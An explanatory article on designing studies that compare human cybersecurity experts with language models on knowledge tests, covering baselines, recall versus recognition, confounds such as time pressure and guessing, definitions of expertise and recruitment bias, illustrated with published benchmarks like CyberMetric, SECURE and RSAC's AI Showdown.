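# Comparing human experts and language models on cybersecurity knowledge: study design, participants and confounds

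## What a human–model knowledge comparison measures

In a human–model knowledge comparison, researchers give people and language models the same questions and compare their scores. A language model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that has learned from large amounts of text and answers questions in words. In studies of cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data from attack, the people are usually security professionals, academics or students. The questions cover topics such as encryption, network defence and attackers' methods.

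Most of these studies report that the models score higher than the people. In 2025, 279 visitors to a large security conference played a quiz called AI Showdown. The organiser, RSAC, reports in *Human Experts Can’t Beat Most LLMs at a Cybersecurity Knowledge Competition* that the players got nearly 33% of their answers wrong and that 36 of the 39 models did better.

A result like this would show that models know more about security than professionals do only if several conditions held. The players must resemble the professionals the claim is about. The questions must cover what those professionals need to know, the marking must be correct, and the models must not have seen the questions in training. Both sides must have comparable time, help and motivation. The gap must be too large to be explained by chance. Each point on the quiz must also reflect a piece of knowledge, and whether it does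 depends on the kind of knowledge meant.

### Basic terms

Most of the comparisons use multiple-choice questions, usually with four options. Test-takers answer open-ended questions in their own words. Researchers mark both types of answer against an answer key, which lists what the study counts as correct.

The human baseline against which researchers judge a model is the score of a stated group of people on the same questions. It depends on the group, so first-year students and a bank's incident-response team would produce very different baselines. Some studies have no baseline in this sense. In *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) tested models on questions in the style of professional certification exams but tested no people. They used 80%, a typical pass mark, as their "human expert baseline". A pass mark is the minimum score an examiner accepts, and certificate holders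 may score well above it on exam day and below it five years later.

A closed-book test allows no search, notes, tools or help from others. Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) gave the human participants in *CyberMetric* 80 closed-book questions. Because this format isolates memory, it suits claims about what people remember much better than claims about how they do their jobs, where they can look things up.

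A confound is a difference between the experts and the model, other than knowledge, that could produce the gap in scores. Fatigue is one example, since an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out. Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 40 to 60 minutes to answer their 80 questions. If people's accuracy falls in the last 15 minutes and the model's does not, part of the final gap is due to fatigue, not a difference in knowledge.

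### Recognising a fact, recalling it and using it

A test can ask someone to recognise a fact, to recall and explain it, or to use it at work. Multiple-choice questions ask for recognition, and they also reward guessing. Suppose a test-taker knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among four options for the rest. The expected score is then

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (4*s* − 1)/3.

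On a four-option multiple-choice test, a person who guesses blindly whenever they don't know the answer scores 70% if they know 60% of the answers, and 90% if they know about 87%. Real test-takers do better than blind guessing. Someone who can always rule out two wrong options and guesses between the other two scores 70% while knowing only 40% of the answers.

In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested recognition and recall on the same material. In capture-the-flag contests, players break into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string of text. The researchers extracted 1,996 points of technical knowledge from published solutions to such contests and turned each into a multiple-choice question and an open-ended one. In one question, an attacker can run commands on a system but sees only whether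 each command succeeded or failed. The test-taker must choose which of four command sequences would reveal whether any file has a name beginning with "f". The correct one lists the files, keeps the names that start with "f", counts them and checks the count. For the open-ended version, the researchers changed "which of the below" to "what" and deleted the options, so the test-taker had to compose the command.

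The score of GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, fell from 87.83% to 50.70%, and that of five undergraduate contest players, who answered a sample of each kind of question, fell from 63.33% to 32.66%. By the formula above, the loss of lucky guesses explains only about 4 of the model's 37 lost points but about 12 of the students' 31. The rest reflects the greater difficulty of producing a command than recognizing one, and a strict marking rule that required answers to work unchanged. RSAC also reports that models' accuracy drops substantially when the same questions are open-ended.

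Using knowledge at work is a further step. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI took this up in a white paper of 2024. They proposed, as Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models* describes, to test models on the same branches of knowledge on which one would test a human security operator:

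- Theoretical knowledge is foundational, textbook information.
- Practical knowledge is the ability to solve self-contained security problems.
- Applied knowledge is the ability to reach higher-level objectives in open-ended situations.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, can illustrate theoretical, practical and applied knowledge. Knowing which factors enter the rating is theoretical knowledge. Working out the rating of a particular flaw is practical knowledge. For example, a flaw scores 9.8 if an attacker can exploit it easily over a network, without an account or any action by a user, and it causes complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Applied knowledge is needed when a hospital has that flaw on forty servers but can take only five offline tonight, and someone has to choose the five and protect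 the rest until morning.

In *SECURE*, Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 such rating calculations, and the best model of the time was off by 0.81 points on average. The people in that study answered only questions from other parts of the test. Almost all the questions that researchers have given to both people and models test theoretical knowledge, though the open-ended questions of Ji and colleagues, which require a working command, come close to testing practical knowledge.

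The institute and OpenAI held that factual recall is not enough to judge a model's use in security. Sam Perl, an institute analyst and co-author of the white paper, asked whether a model with a lot of knowledge also knows how to "deploy it correctly in the right order" and weigh trade-offs. The same question applies to a person who has just passed an exam.

### Performance and competence

Even when a study tests only theoretical knowledge, a score can misrepresent what the participant knows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explained this with a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Performance is what the system does when asked to show that knowledge. Performance constraints, such as limited memory, attention or motor control,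 can keep a system from showing what it knows. A native speaker of English may say "I swimmed yesterday" and still know the past tense of "swim". Infants' poor motor control hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys, yet in experiments they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

A security analyst who knows the right answer can still choose the wrong one under time pressure. Suppose an attacker has stolen the token that keeps an employee logged in to a website, and the question asks what will lock the attacker out. The analyst knows that the right answer is to cancel the open sessions. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password at login, won't help because the attacker is already past the login. But it is the first option in the list and nearly always good advice, so the analyst,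 in a hurry, clicks on it and notices the mistake a second later. Players in AI Showdown faced this kind of pressure, since they lost more points the longer they took. Sanchez, in *Inside the AI Showdown Challenge by RSAC Labs*, reports that they often chose multi-factor authentication when it was an option because they knew it as good security practice.

Models also lose points for superficial reasons. In tests by Tihanyi and colleagues, Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini got 5% of the 80 four-option questions right, where blind guessing would average 25%. Ignorance alone does not push a score that far below chance, so the model's replies were probably not in the format the marking required. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 38.75% in its raw form and 81.25% after being tuned to follow instructions. Such tuning probably adds much less security knowledge than that jump suggests. *On Benchmarking Human-like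 Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank in which the incidental demands of a task hid what models could do.

When test conditions might explain a gap in performance, Firestone suggests removing the suspected constraint and testing again. Otherwise the losing side could always blame the conditions, and no comparison would settle anything. For example, chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but the reason might be their vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made a real difference in competence the better explanation. Firestone, who wrote mainly about image recognition, describes three ways to make a comparison fairer: put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on the people, or give each side a version of the task that fits it. On a security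 quiz, the simplest version is to remove the time limit for the people and measure how much of the gap remains.

Whether a constraint such as a time limit belongs in a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. RSAC's researchers wanted to see whether people could answer quickly by instinct, so a time limit was appropriate. Speed can matter in practice, since an analyst who needs ten minutes to remember how to contain an intrusion may be too late. But if the results are used to support a claim about knowledge, the time limit is a confound.

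### The published comparisons

The table lists six comparisons from 2024 to 2026. One of them, *Assessing LLMs models’ knowledge of automotive cyberthreats benchmarking autoISAC framework* (Scarano, Mannella and colleagues, 2025), is about attacks on cars.

| Comparison | Year | People | Questions | Human score | Best model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric (Tihanyi and colleagues) | 2024 | 30 | 80 | 72.24% (19 experienced participants) | 96.25% |
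| SECURE (Bhusal and colleagues) | 2024 | 14 | 75, in three sets | 77%, 78% and 68% | 88.6%, 90.4% and 87.6% |
| CTFKnow (Ji and colleagues) | 2025 | 5 | 90 multiple-choice, 30 open-ended | 63.33% and 32.66% | 87.83% and 51.90% |
| Automotive study (Scarano and colleagues) | 2025 | 17 | 25 | 64.7% | 100% |
| AI Showdown (RSAC) | 2025 | 279 | 625 in the pool | about 67% | not given |
| CyberCertBench (Keppler and colleagues) | 2026 | none | 437, in four sets | none (80% pass mark) | 91.5%, 62.4%, 88.4% and 81.1% |

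In SECURE and CTFKnow, people answered a sample of the questions, while the models answered all of them. CyberMetric reports a mean of 72.24%, but the 19 individual scores in the same paper average 75.3%. The 279 players of AI Showdown gave 2,439 answers, so each answered about nine of the 625 questions on average.

The model scores are out of date. No model in the table is newer than 2025, and the two rows from 2024 cover even older models. When Keppler and colleagues ran the 80 CyberMetric questions again, one model scored 100% and many others scored at least 97.5%.

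### The order of decisions

Researchers comparing human and model knowledge decide on the claim, the people, the questions, the conditions, the analysis and the report. The order matters because each choice limits the ones after it.

To show that a model knows more about handling ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, than working incident responders do, a study has to test working responders. Students and conference visitors are not suitable substitutes, however easy they are to find. The questions have to cover what responders need to know about ransomware, and someone has to check the answer key before the responders or the model are tested.

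The test conditions also depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is about memory, humans and models should both answer closed-book and without a tight time limit, but a tight limit is appropriate if the claim is about the first ten minutes of an attack.

Before anyone answers a question, the researchers decide which scores they will compare and work out how large a gap chance alone could produce. A team that starts with an existing question set and recruits whoever is nearby can still do useful work, but it must narrow its claim to fit those people and questions. The report then claims no more than the earlier choices support, and gives the exact model version and test date.

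## Deciding who counts as an expert

Researchers who claim that a model knows more than experts need to specify which experts they mean. Tihanyi and colleagues use the word for three groups in their paper on CyberMetric. They describe a study of 30 human experts, but 11 had no experience in cybersecurity. They compare the models with the average score of the "expert humans", the 19 participants with at least a year's experience. The experts who checked the 80 questions all had at least ten years' experience and internationally recognised certificates. A model that beats the 30 participants could still score lower than the people who checked the questions.

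The right comparison group depends on the claim the study is testing. A company that wants its junior analysts to ask a model instead of a senior colleague needs to compare the model with senior colleagues. A university that wants to know whether a model could pass its security course can compare it with its own students.

Readers can judge a study's choice of experts only if the researchers describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' abilities in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. For an "expert" baseline, it also calls for the participants' specific fields and their education or professional experience. Cybersecurity studies need the same detail because a firewall administrator and a cryptographer are both experts but know very different things.

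### Five yardsticks

Researchers can measure a model against people in at least five ways. Each supports a different sentence if the model scores higher.

| Yardstick | The score to beat | What a higher model score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Average practitioner | The mean of a sample from the target population | "The model scores higher than the average incident responder." |
| Specialist in their own specialty | The mean of people who answer only questions from their own area | "The model scores higher on malware questions than malware analysts do." |
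| Best individual | The highest score in the group | "None of the 20 people tested did as well as the model." |
| Pooled group answer | The score of answers that a group reaches by vote, averaging or discussion | "The model scores higher than a team of five analysts." |
| Certification pass mark | The minimum score an examiner accepts | "The model would pass this exam." |

A model can score higher than the average practitioner but lower than many individual practitioners. In CyberMetric, the tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 81.25%, while the 19 experienced participants averaged 75.3%. Eight of those participants scored higher than the model.

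The best individual is much harder to beat than the average. In the automotive study by Scarano and colleagues, 17 people answered 25 questions and averaged 64.7%, with scores from 40% to 92%. All five models beat the average, but only two beat the three people who scored 92%. One model tied with them, and two scored lower.

A top score is partly luck, however. If all 17 participants had been equally knowledgeable, each with a 64.7% chance of getting any question right, the highest score would still have been about 82% on average. The real scores varied more than luck alone would explain, so the participants did differ in knowledge. The top score also tends to rise with the number of people tested, so it means little without that number.

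Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline in *TasteVal*, which measures how well models design experiments in AI research. They recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the eight tasks, and at least two people attempted each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as this baseline to reach the same results. With an average of three attempts per task, one more strong researcher could have raised the baseline noticeably.

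Pooling answers by majority vote can make a group more accurate than its individual members. If five analysts each have a 75% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, at least three of them will be right about 90% of the time. But real errors are not independent. No more than a quarter of CyberMetric's participants correctly answered each of its five hardest questions, and on such questions a majority vote would usually be wrong.

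Discussion also helps. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) gave 123 life scientists in six workshops between five and ten factual questions each, all with numerical answers. The participants answered alone, saw and usually discussed one another's answers, and then answered again. In five of the six workshops, the group's average was at least about as accurate as the answers of its most highly regarded member. This comparison favors the group, because it uses the group's answers from after the discussion and the member's from before it. Still, security teams normally confer on hard cases, whereas the human scores in the published security comparisons are averages of people working alone.

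### What a pass mark tells

In the Angoff method, a common way to set a pass mark, judges estimate how likely a barely competent candidate is to answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the average of their estimates, so it is the score they expect from such a candidate, who knows less than a typical certificate holder and much less than an expert.

*Application of objective structured clinical examination (OSCE)* describes an exam in Kampo, traditional Japanese medicine, for which the examiners set a pass mark of 62% using the Angoff method. Three examinees with more than eight years' experience averaged 80%, and the other eight examinees averaged 67%. A model that scored 65% would have passed this exam but done worse than the average non-expert.

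Keppler and colleagues call their 80% pass mark a "human expert baseline", although they also describe it as the minimum competency expected of a certified professional. They took the figure from exams such as Cisco's and applied it to all four of their question sets. But a pass mark depends on how hard the questions are, so it is valid only for the exam it was set for. CyberCertBench's questions came from websites where candidates tend to share the questions they found difficult or surprising, so certified engineers might score well below 80% on them.

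The top models scored 80% or higher on the Cisco questions, so they would probably pass an exam of this kind. However, no expert answered the questions, so the scores do not justify Keppler and colleagues' conclusion that the leading models have reached "human expert level" in general networking and IT security.

A pass mark can also make models look too weak. The best model scored only 62.4% on questions about configuring products from Fortinet, a security company. Keppler and colleagues conclude that models lack this kind of knowledge. An engineer who works with these products every day would probably agree, but many other security professionals have never configured a Fortinet firewall and might score lower than the model.

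Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, used an even stricter standard but didn't test people. They wrote 11,050 multiple-choice questions on 345 points of knowledge and defined expert level on a point as answering 100% of its questions correctly. The best of their 12 models answered 85.42% of the questions correctly overall, and they concluded that models still fell short of experts.

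Wang and colleagues also marked strictly, giving a model credit for a question only if it chose the right answer in all twenty runs, five for each of four orderings of the options. A person who knew the answer but slipped once in a hundred attempts would get credit only 82% of the time. The paper's reviewers doubted whether the test approximated the knowledge of human analysts. Wang and colleagues agreed that this needed checking but said they lacked the time and money to survey experts.

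### The same scores under different definitions

Tihanyi and colleagues published every CyberMetric participant's score and years of experience, so their data show how much the definition of an expert can change a result. The table groups those scores by experience and leaves out two people whom the researchers disqualified for using GPT-3.5.

| Participants | Number | Average score | Models with a higher score (of 25) |
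|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone whose score counted | 28 | 66.1% | 13 |
| At least a year's experience | 19 | 75.3% | 11 |
| More than ten years' experience | 5 | 85.8% | 6 |
| Best individual | 1 | 88.8% | 6 |

Llama 2 70B (75%) and Qwen1.5 7B (73.75%) beat the 28 people but lose to the 19 with experience. Five more models beat the 19 and lose to the five veterans:

- Mistral 7B Instruct (78.75%)
- Zephyr 7B (80.94%)
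- Llama 3 8B Instruct (81.25%)
- Flan-T5-XXL (81.94%)
- Gemma 1.1 7B (82.5%)

The six models that beat every group also beat the best individual, but Falcon 180B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.0 did so by a single question, answering 72 of the 80 correctly compared with the individual's 71. The leading models that Keppler and colleagues tested later had perfect or nearly perfect scores on these questions, so the definition of an expert no longer determines whether humans or models score higher on this test, though it still can on harder tests.

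Tihanyi and colleagues report an average of 72.24% for the 19 experienced participants, which is probably an error. Two of the participants scored 58.75%, and omitting one of those scores from the sum while still dividing by 19 gives exactly 72.24%. Llama 2 70B and Qwen1.5 7B beat the reported average but not the correct one.

In SECURE, Bhusal and colleagues tested seven doctoral students, who averaged 77.3%, and seven industry professionals, who averaged 72.2%, so the expert score depends on which group counts as experts. The students may have known the reference material better, since the questions came from public catalogues of attacks and software weaknesses that researchers often use. But the groups were so small that the gap would have disappeared if two of the professionals had each scored 18 points higher.

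The best models in SECURE comfortably outscored both the students and the professionals. The weakest, Mistral 7B, averaged about 74% on the three sets of questions that people also answered, which put it above the professionals but below the students. A study meant to draw conclusions about working analysts should use the professionals' score as its baseline, even though it is lower than the students'.

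Scarano and colleagues describe their 17 participants as domain experts. Eight of them rated their own automotive expertise as low, and 12 worked or studied at universities. Their average score of 64.7% is therefore a fair baseline for a mixed group of academics and engineers who know security, hardware or cars, but a poor one for car-security specialists. The only participant who claimed very high automotive expertise, a junior engineer with less than three years' experience, scored 92%, but so did a senior engineer who claimed little.

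### Criteria for choosing experts

Years of experience are easy to ask about and usually possible to verify. In CyberMetric, the average score rises with experience, from 46.5% for participants with none to 69.8% for one to five years, 76.3% for five to ten years and 85.8% for more than ten. Individual scores vary a lot, though. Two of the ten people with one to five years' experience scored 87.5% and 86.25%, above the average for those with more than ten years.

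Years of experience may also be a proxy for something else, such as formal qualifications. Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, asked 481 health professionals in Germany to judge from 30 photographs of chronic wounds whether fluid had softened the skin. Those with more than five years' experience were right 80.4% of the time, and the rest 73.1%. But when the researchers adjusted for the participants' other characteristics, years of experience made no measurable difference, while a relevant formal qualification added about eight percentage points.

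The same study shows how the choice of criterion affects a comparison with AI. An image-recognition system got 90% of the photographs right, which was statistically significantly better than the 73.2% average for people without the qualification, but not significantly better than the 85% average for qualified people.

Experience probably teaches most where people soon find out whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who see the next day whether it rained. A security analyst who dismisses an alert as harmless may never learn that it was a real attack, so ten years of dismissing alerts may teach the analyst little.

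Choosing participants by job role matches them to a study's claim more closely than choosing them by years of experience. The NICE Framework, a US government guide to the cybersecurity workforce, divides the work into roles such as incident response, digital forensics and vulnerability analysis, and lists the tasks, knowledge and skills for each. Researchers studying incident responders can ask candidates which of that role's tasks they have done in the past year, and can write test questions from the knowledge listed for it. Asking about tasks is more reliable than going by job titles, since a "security engineer" may configure firewalls at one company and review code at another.

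Wang and colleagues matched the requirements in the descriptions of six jobs at Google, Amazon and Microsoft to their 345 points of knowledge, because real jobs don't usually require all of them. Even the best models scored below 90% for every job. But nobody has measured how the people who hold those jobs would score, and holding a job does not prove someone is good at it.

Certificates are easy to check and show that the holder once knew a defined body of material. CyberMetric's top scorer had three, one covering security management broadly, one testing the ability to break into systems, and one for auditors. But knowledge fades after the exam. Certificate holders have also practised answering exam questions, which can raise their scores in a study with similar questions without making them better at their jobs.

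Degrees are similarly easy to check, but people with higher degrees often have more experience too. The five experienced CyberMetric participants with doctorates averaged 82.5%, and the other 14 averaged 72.8%. Four of those five also had more than ten years' experience. The fifth had one to five years and scored 70%. The one participant with more than ten years' experience whose highest degree was a bachelor's scored 86.25%. Experience may well explain the whole difference between the two groups.

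People with doctorates may also have experience only in research, not in practice. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of how people detect network intrusions with a model's help, recruited 24 people who were studying or researching cybersecurity, 12 of them with doctorates. It classed them all as trainees because none was a professional security analyst or had hands-on experience of the task. By that standard, some of the doctoral students in SECURE's human baseline might be trainees too.

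Self-ratings are easy to collect and can cover exactly the topic of the test. They work moderately well among people with similar backgrounds. In a test of research methods reported in *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught*, people who called themselves experts scored 81%, those who chose "sort of expert" 75%, and those who chose "no expert" 66%. But people compare themselves with those around them. Graduates of methods-heavy subjects who called themselves non-experts scored 86%, higher than self-described experts with degrees in biology (83%) and psychology (79%). Similarly, a security engineer who works with cryptographers may rate their own knowledge low even if it would impress most other engineers.

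Peer nomination draws on what colleagues have seen, such as who gets called during an attack, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Burgman and colleagues had workshop participants rate themselves and each other from 0 to 10 before asking them questions. The self-ratings and peer ratings were closely correlated (0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation). However, peer ratings had no statistically significant link to accuracy in any of the workshops, either before or after the discussion.

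With so few questions per person, chance could have hidden a moderate link. But *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar result for 76 experts on the Great Barrier Reef. Their accuracy did not clearly differ by academic title, employer, age, or whether they had joined through another participant's recommendation or an advertisement. Both studies asked for numerical estimates, which require judgement as well as memory. Reputation might be a better guide to who remembers security facts, but this would need checking.

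A screening test measures knowledge directly. Burgman and colleagues found that every group contained at least one consistently accurate person, and a test could find such people where reputation does not. The screening questions have to differ from the scored questions, however, or the reasoning becomes circular. If researchers kept only the CyberMetric participants who scored at least 80%, the remaining eight would average 85.6%, almost the same as the veterans, simply because of the cutoff. Even with separate questions, a high cutoff removes ordinary practitioners, so the results no longer apply to the average one.

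For a claim about working professionals, it is usually best to start by selecting participants by job role and minimum time in that role. A short, fairly easy screening test can then remove people who don't have the background they claim. Degrees, certificates and self-ratings are worth recording too, since readers may want scores for a narrower group.

Strict criteria leave few people to test. *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021), a review of studies from 2008 to 2018, notes that researchers have limited channels and no established method for recruiting experts, and that heavy workloads make experts less willing to take part. For *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), a study of whether experts trust models to write rules for detecting intrusions, researchers contacted 137 people, received 17 responses, and based their results on the ten respondents with the most expertise.

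Five veterans suit a claim about highly experienced professionals better than 28 people of all levels do, but one unusual participant can shift a five-person average by several points. Researchers should set the criteria for expertise before seeing any scores. Otherwise they can choose, perhaps without noticing, the definition that gives the result they expected.

### Specialists and the breadth of the field

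Even carefully chosen experts know only part of their field well. CyberMetric's questions cover cryptography, cloud security, penetration testing, disaster recovery and legal compliance, among other topics. One of the hardest questions for the participants was what keeps an encryption scheme called DLIES secure. The answer depends on a German government guideline from 2023 that sets minimum sizes for the numbers the scheme uses. An excellent penetration tester has no reason to know this, though a cryptographer might.

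A model is trained on text from all these areas, so a test of the whole field favours it over any specialist. Suppose seven specialists, one from each area, take a test with equal numbers of questions from the seven areas. Each gets 95% right in their own area and 65% in each of the other six, for a total of about 69%. A model that gets 85% right in every area scores about 16 points higher than each specialist overall, even though each specialist scores 10 points higher than the model in their own area.

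Whether this is a flaw depends on the claim the study is meant to support. Breadth is an advantage for a small company whose only security employee handles everything from passwords to contracts. A bank with a separate team for each area gains less from it, because its cryptographers can answer the cryptography questions. For the bank, the fair comparison is with a specialist answering questions from their own specialty.

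Two biology tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (2025) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, give experts sets of questions tailored to their own areas. Both include questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment fails. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a score of 31% on the pathogen test is enough to beat the median expert. The 13 models in that report scored between 48.3% and 61%.

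Matching experts to questions in their own areas makes this result more convincing than a win over biologists who had to answer questions outside theirs. The comparison is still imperfect because each expert answered only a subset of the test, while the models' scores cover all of it. Scoring a model separately on each expert's subset and averaging the differences between the model's and the experts' scores would correct this.

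*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) matched questions to people's expertise across a much wider range of subjects. It asked people and models to predict the results of recent experiments in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. One group of experts wrote the questions, and a separate group, three quarters of whom held doctorates, served as the human baseline. The baseline experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models between 14% and 26%.

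The researchers matched participants to subjects loosely. Their table of who answered what lists zoology among the specialties for particle physics, and oceanography among those for genetics. The zoologist may also have trained in physics, but the table does not show it. If some participants were working outside their fields, the human score is lower than specialists would have achieved, and the models that narrowly beat it might not beat specialists.

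A security study can use the same design. The researchers label each question with an area, ask participants which areas they have worked in recently, and assign questions accordingly. A study with 15 specialists in each of seven areas needs 105 people. A smaller study can cover two or three areas and limit its claim to those.

Researchers can also have everyone answer a short set of questions from across the whole field. The study then has both a specialist score and a general one, so readers can see how much of the model's lead comes from breadth.

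## Recruiting the participants

After deciding who counts as an expert, researchers have to find experts and persuade them to answer questions. The target population is everyone the study's conclusions are meant to cover, such as all working incident responders in Europe. Nobody keeps a full list of them, so researchers recruit from a sampling frame, the list or place where they can reach people, such as an association's mailing list or a conference. Selection bias occurs when participants would score differently, on average, from the target population.

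It helps to define the population before choosing the sampling frame. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people across many mental abilities, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a claim about people in general, but a claim about security work needs a population defined by the work, such as "people who spent at least half their working hours in the past year responding to security incidents". Conference attendees are a poor sampling frame for this population because they exclude the responders who stayed at work and include many people who have never handled an incident.

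### Who played AI Showdown

RSAC describes the human baseline from AI Showdown as the largest in cybersecurity. The 279 players at the 2025 conference gave 2,439 answers across 21 topics, or about four for each of the 625 questions, and got nearly 33% wrong. Only three of the 39 models did worse: Llama 7B, from the first generation of Meta's Llama models, and two tiny versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The models did better than the players on every topic, and their error rate on their worst topic, open-source tools (17%), was lower than the players' error rate on their best, law (19%).

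These figures come from a blog post. RSAC's *Research Publications* also lists *Know-It-All?: A Human-Calibrated LLM Benchmark for Cybersecurity Knowledge*, a paper on the benchmark by eight researchers, but gives no date or venue.

RSAC says its human experts were "hardly novices", citing the 49% of conference attendees who report at least ten years in the industry. But that figure covers attendees in general, and RSAC attributes it to its 2026 conference, a year after the game. The conference draws tens of thousands of people, so at most about one in a hundred played, and the players may have been more or less experienced than other attendees. RSAC itself calls them a convenience sample of attendees who chose to play, not a random sample of practitioners.

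The design of the game probably affected who played. According to Sanchez, players signed in with a Google account or an RSAC membership and could see their place on a leaderboard. A leaderboard attracts competitive people and may put off well-known experts who don't want to be seen ranking low.

Players also picked their own topics, so the overall average depends on how often they picked each one. They got more than 80% right on privacy but only a little over 50% on mobile devices and the internet of things. Suppose they had given 300 answers on privacy, with 80% correct, and 100 on mobile devices, with 50% correct. Their average for the two topics would be 72.5%, compared with 65% if each topic counted equally.

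Averaging the topic scores would remove this effect, but it would not change who chose which topic. If players chose the topics they worked in, such as privacy for privacy lawyers and cryptography for cryptographers, then the models beat near-specialists on all 21 topics, which is more impressive than it looks. The win is less impressive if players chose topics they were curious about.

### How volunteering moves the baseline

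Self-selection can push a human baseline up or down. Suppose a conference has 1,000 visitors who belong to the target population, and they would average 70% if they all took the test. The measured average could be higher if confident people volunteer, or lower if the best experts are too busy and 20 casual visitors from outside the population, such as salespeople, join in.

| Group | Number at the conference | Average score | Players if the confident volunteer | Players if busy experts stay away |
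|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 85% | 20 | 2 |
| Middling | 600 | 70% | 24 | 24 |
| Weak | 200 | 55% | 2 | 8 |
| Casual visitors | not in the population | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| **Human baseline** | | **70%** | **76%** | **61%** |

A model that scores 72% is slightly better than the average member of this population. It would score four points below the confident volunteers and eleven points above the casual participants.

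Among members of the population, the difference between the volunteers' expected average and the true one is approximately

bias = Cov(*p*, *s*) / *p̄*,

where *p* is a person's chance of taking part, *s* is the score they would get, and *p̄* is the average chance of taking part. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if better scorers are more likely to take part and negative if they are less likely to. When the confident volunteer, the covariance is 0.27 and the average chance is 0.046, so the bias is about 5.9 points.

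The number of participants does not appear in this formula. If more advertising doubles everyone's chance of taking part, the covariance and the average chance both double, and the bias stays the same.

*PICon* (2026), a test of how consistently AI characters answer an interviewer's questions, recruited 63 people for a human baseline by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. The researchers stopped after five waves because the results had stabilised. But the sample was skewed towards Koreans, and a sixth wave from the same circles of acquaintances would probably have been skewed too, so the results could be stable and still be wrong.

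Some evidence suggests that willing participants know more than others. In *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies*, Serafini, Horstmann and Naiakshina (2024) surveyed 340 professionals. Those who had taken part in such studies before had 40% more general experience and 50% more security experience than first-timers. Almost all respondents (96.5%) were willing to take part in security studies, but the share among all developers is surely lower, because the respondents had already agreed to fill in a survey.

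The direction of the bias in AI Showdown is unknown. It hardly matters for the best models, because Sanchez reports that models answered almost all the questions correctly. The best would still lead if typical practitioners scored 80% instead of 67%. The bias matters more for the count of 36 models out of 39, since a model that scored 75% would beat the players but lose to those practitioners.

### Where to find participants

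Researchers often recruit people they know. *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (Kaur, Amft and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 59 papers on security experts, administrators and software developers. Professional or personal networks were the most common source, used in 29 papers, while 13 papers recruited at security events. Tihanyi and colleagues also recruited the CyberMetric participants through their own social networks, and by contacting people at universities, research institutions and the four largest accounting and consulting firms. A team with different contacts might have measured a different human baseline.

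More formal frames have their own biases. The table lists typical ones.

| Sampling frame | Whom it tends to over-represent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences | People with a travel budget, managers, salespeople | Little per person, but visitors have only a few minutes |
| Employers | Staff of large firms, and whoever the manager can spare | Long negotiations, legal approval and paid working time |
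| Certification bodies | People who are good at exams and have revised recently | An agreement with the body, but little checking of credentials |
| Professional associations | Established professionals who are active in their field | Little money, but many invitations per participant |
| Universities | Young people and researchers | Little money or time |
| Competition players | People who enjoy breaking into systems | Little money, but few defenders or managers to be found |
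| Paid panels | Freelancers, people with spare time, and some who invent their experience | A fee per person, plus screening |

Kaur and colleagues compared six recruitment sources by giving the same questionnaire to people with software development experience from two freelance marketplaces (Upwork and Freelancer), two platforms for small paid tasks and surveys (MTurk and Prolific), Google's app store and universities. App developers had worked professionally for 11 years on average, and students for 2.1. Average security experience ranged from 1.3 years on Prolific to 4.4 among the app developers, though these differences were not statistically significant.

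App developers were also the hardest to recruit. The researchers emailed 76,978 of them and got 103 usable responses, or one for every 747 emails. Recruiting through events and social media takes a lot of effort too. One team they heard from had contacted 20 mailing lists to find 15 participants.

Paid panels are faster, but people on them have a reason to exaggerate their skills. Kaur and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 42% of the people who advertised programming skills on one platform did not meet the researchers' criteria. They recommend Upwork for small studies that need particular skills, because researchers can inspect each freelancer's profile. For large studies, they recommend MTurk with a screening test. Screening tests have become less reliable since 2022, because unqualified participants can ask a language model for the answers.

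Students are the usual substitute for professionals, but using them is risky. *On the Recruitment of Company Developers for Security Studies* (Serafini, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2023) points out that company developers have performed better in security studies than freelancers or computer science students. If the same holds for knowledge tests, a student baseline makes models look better than a professional one would. It may not hold, though, since the doctoral students in SECURE scored higher than the professionals.

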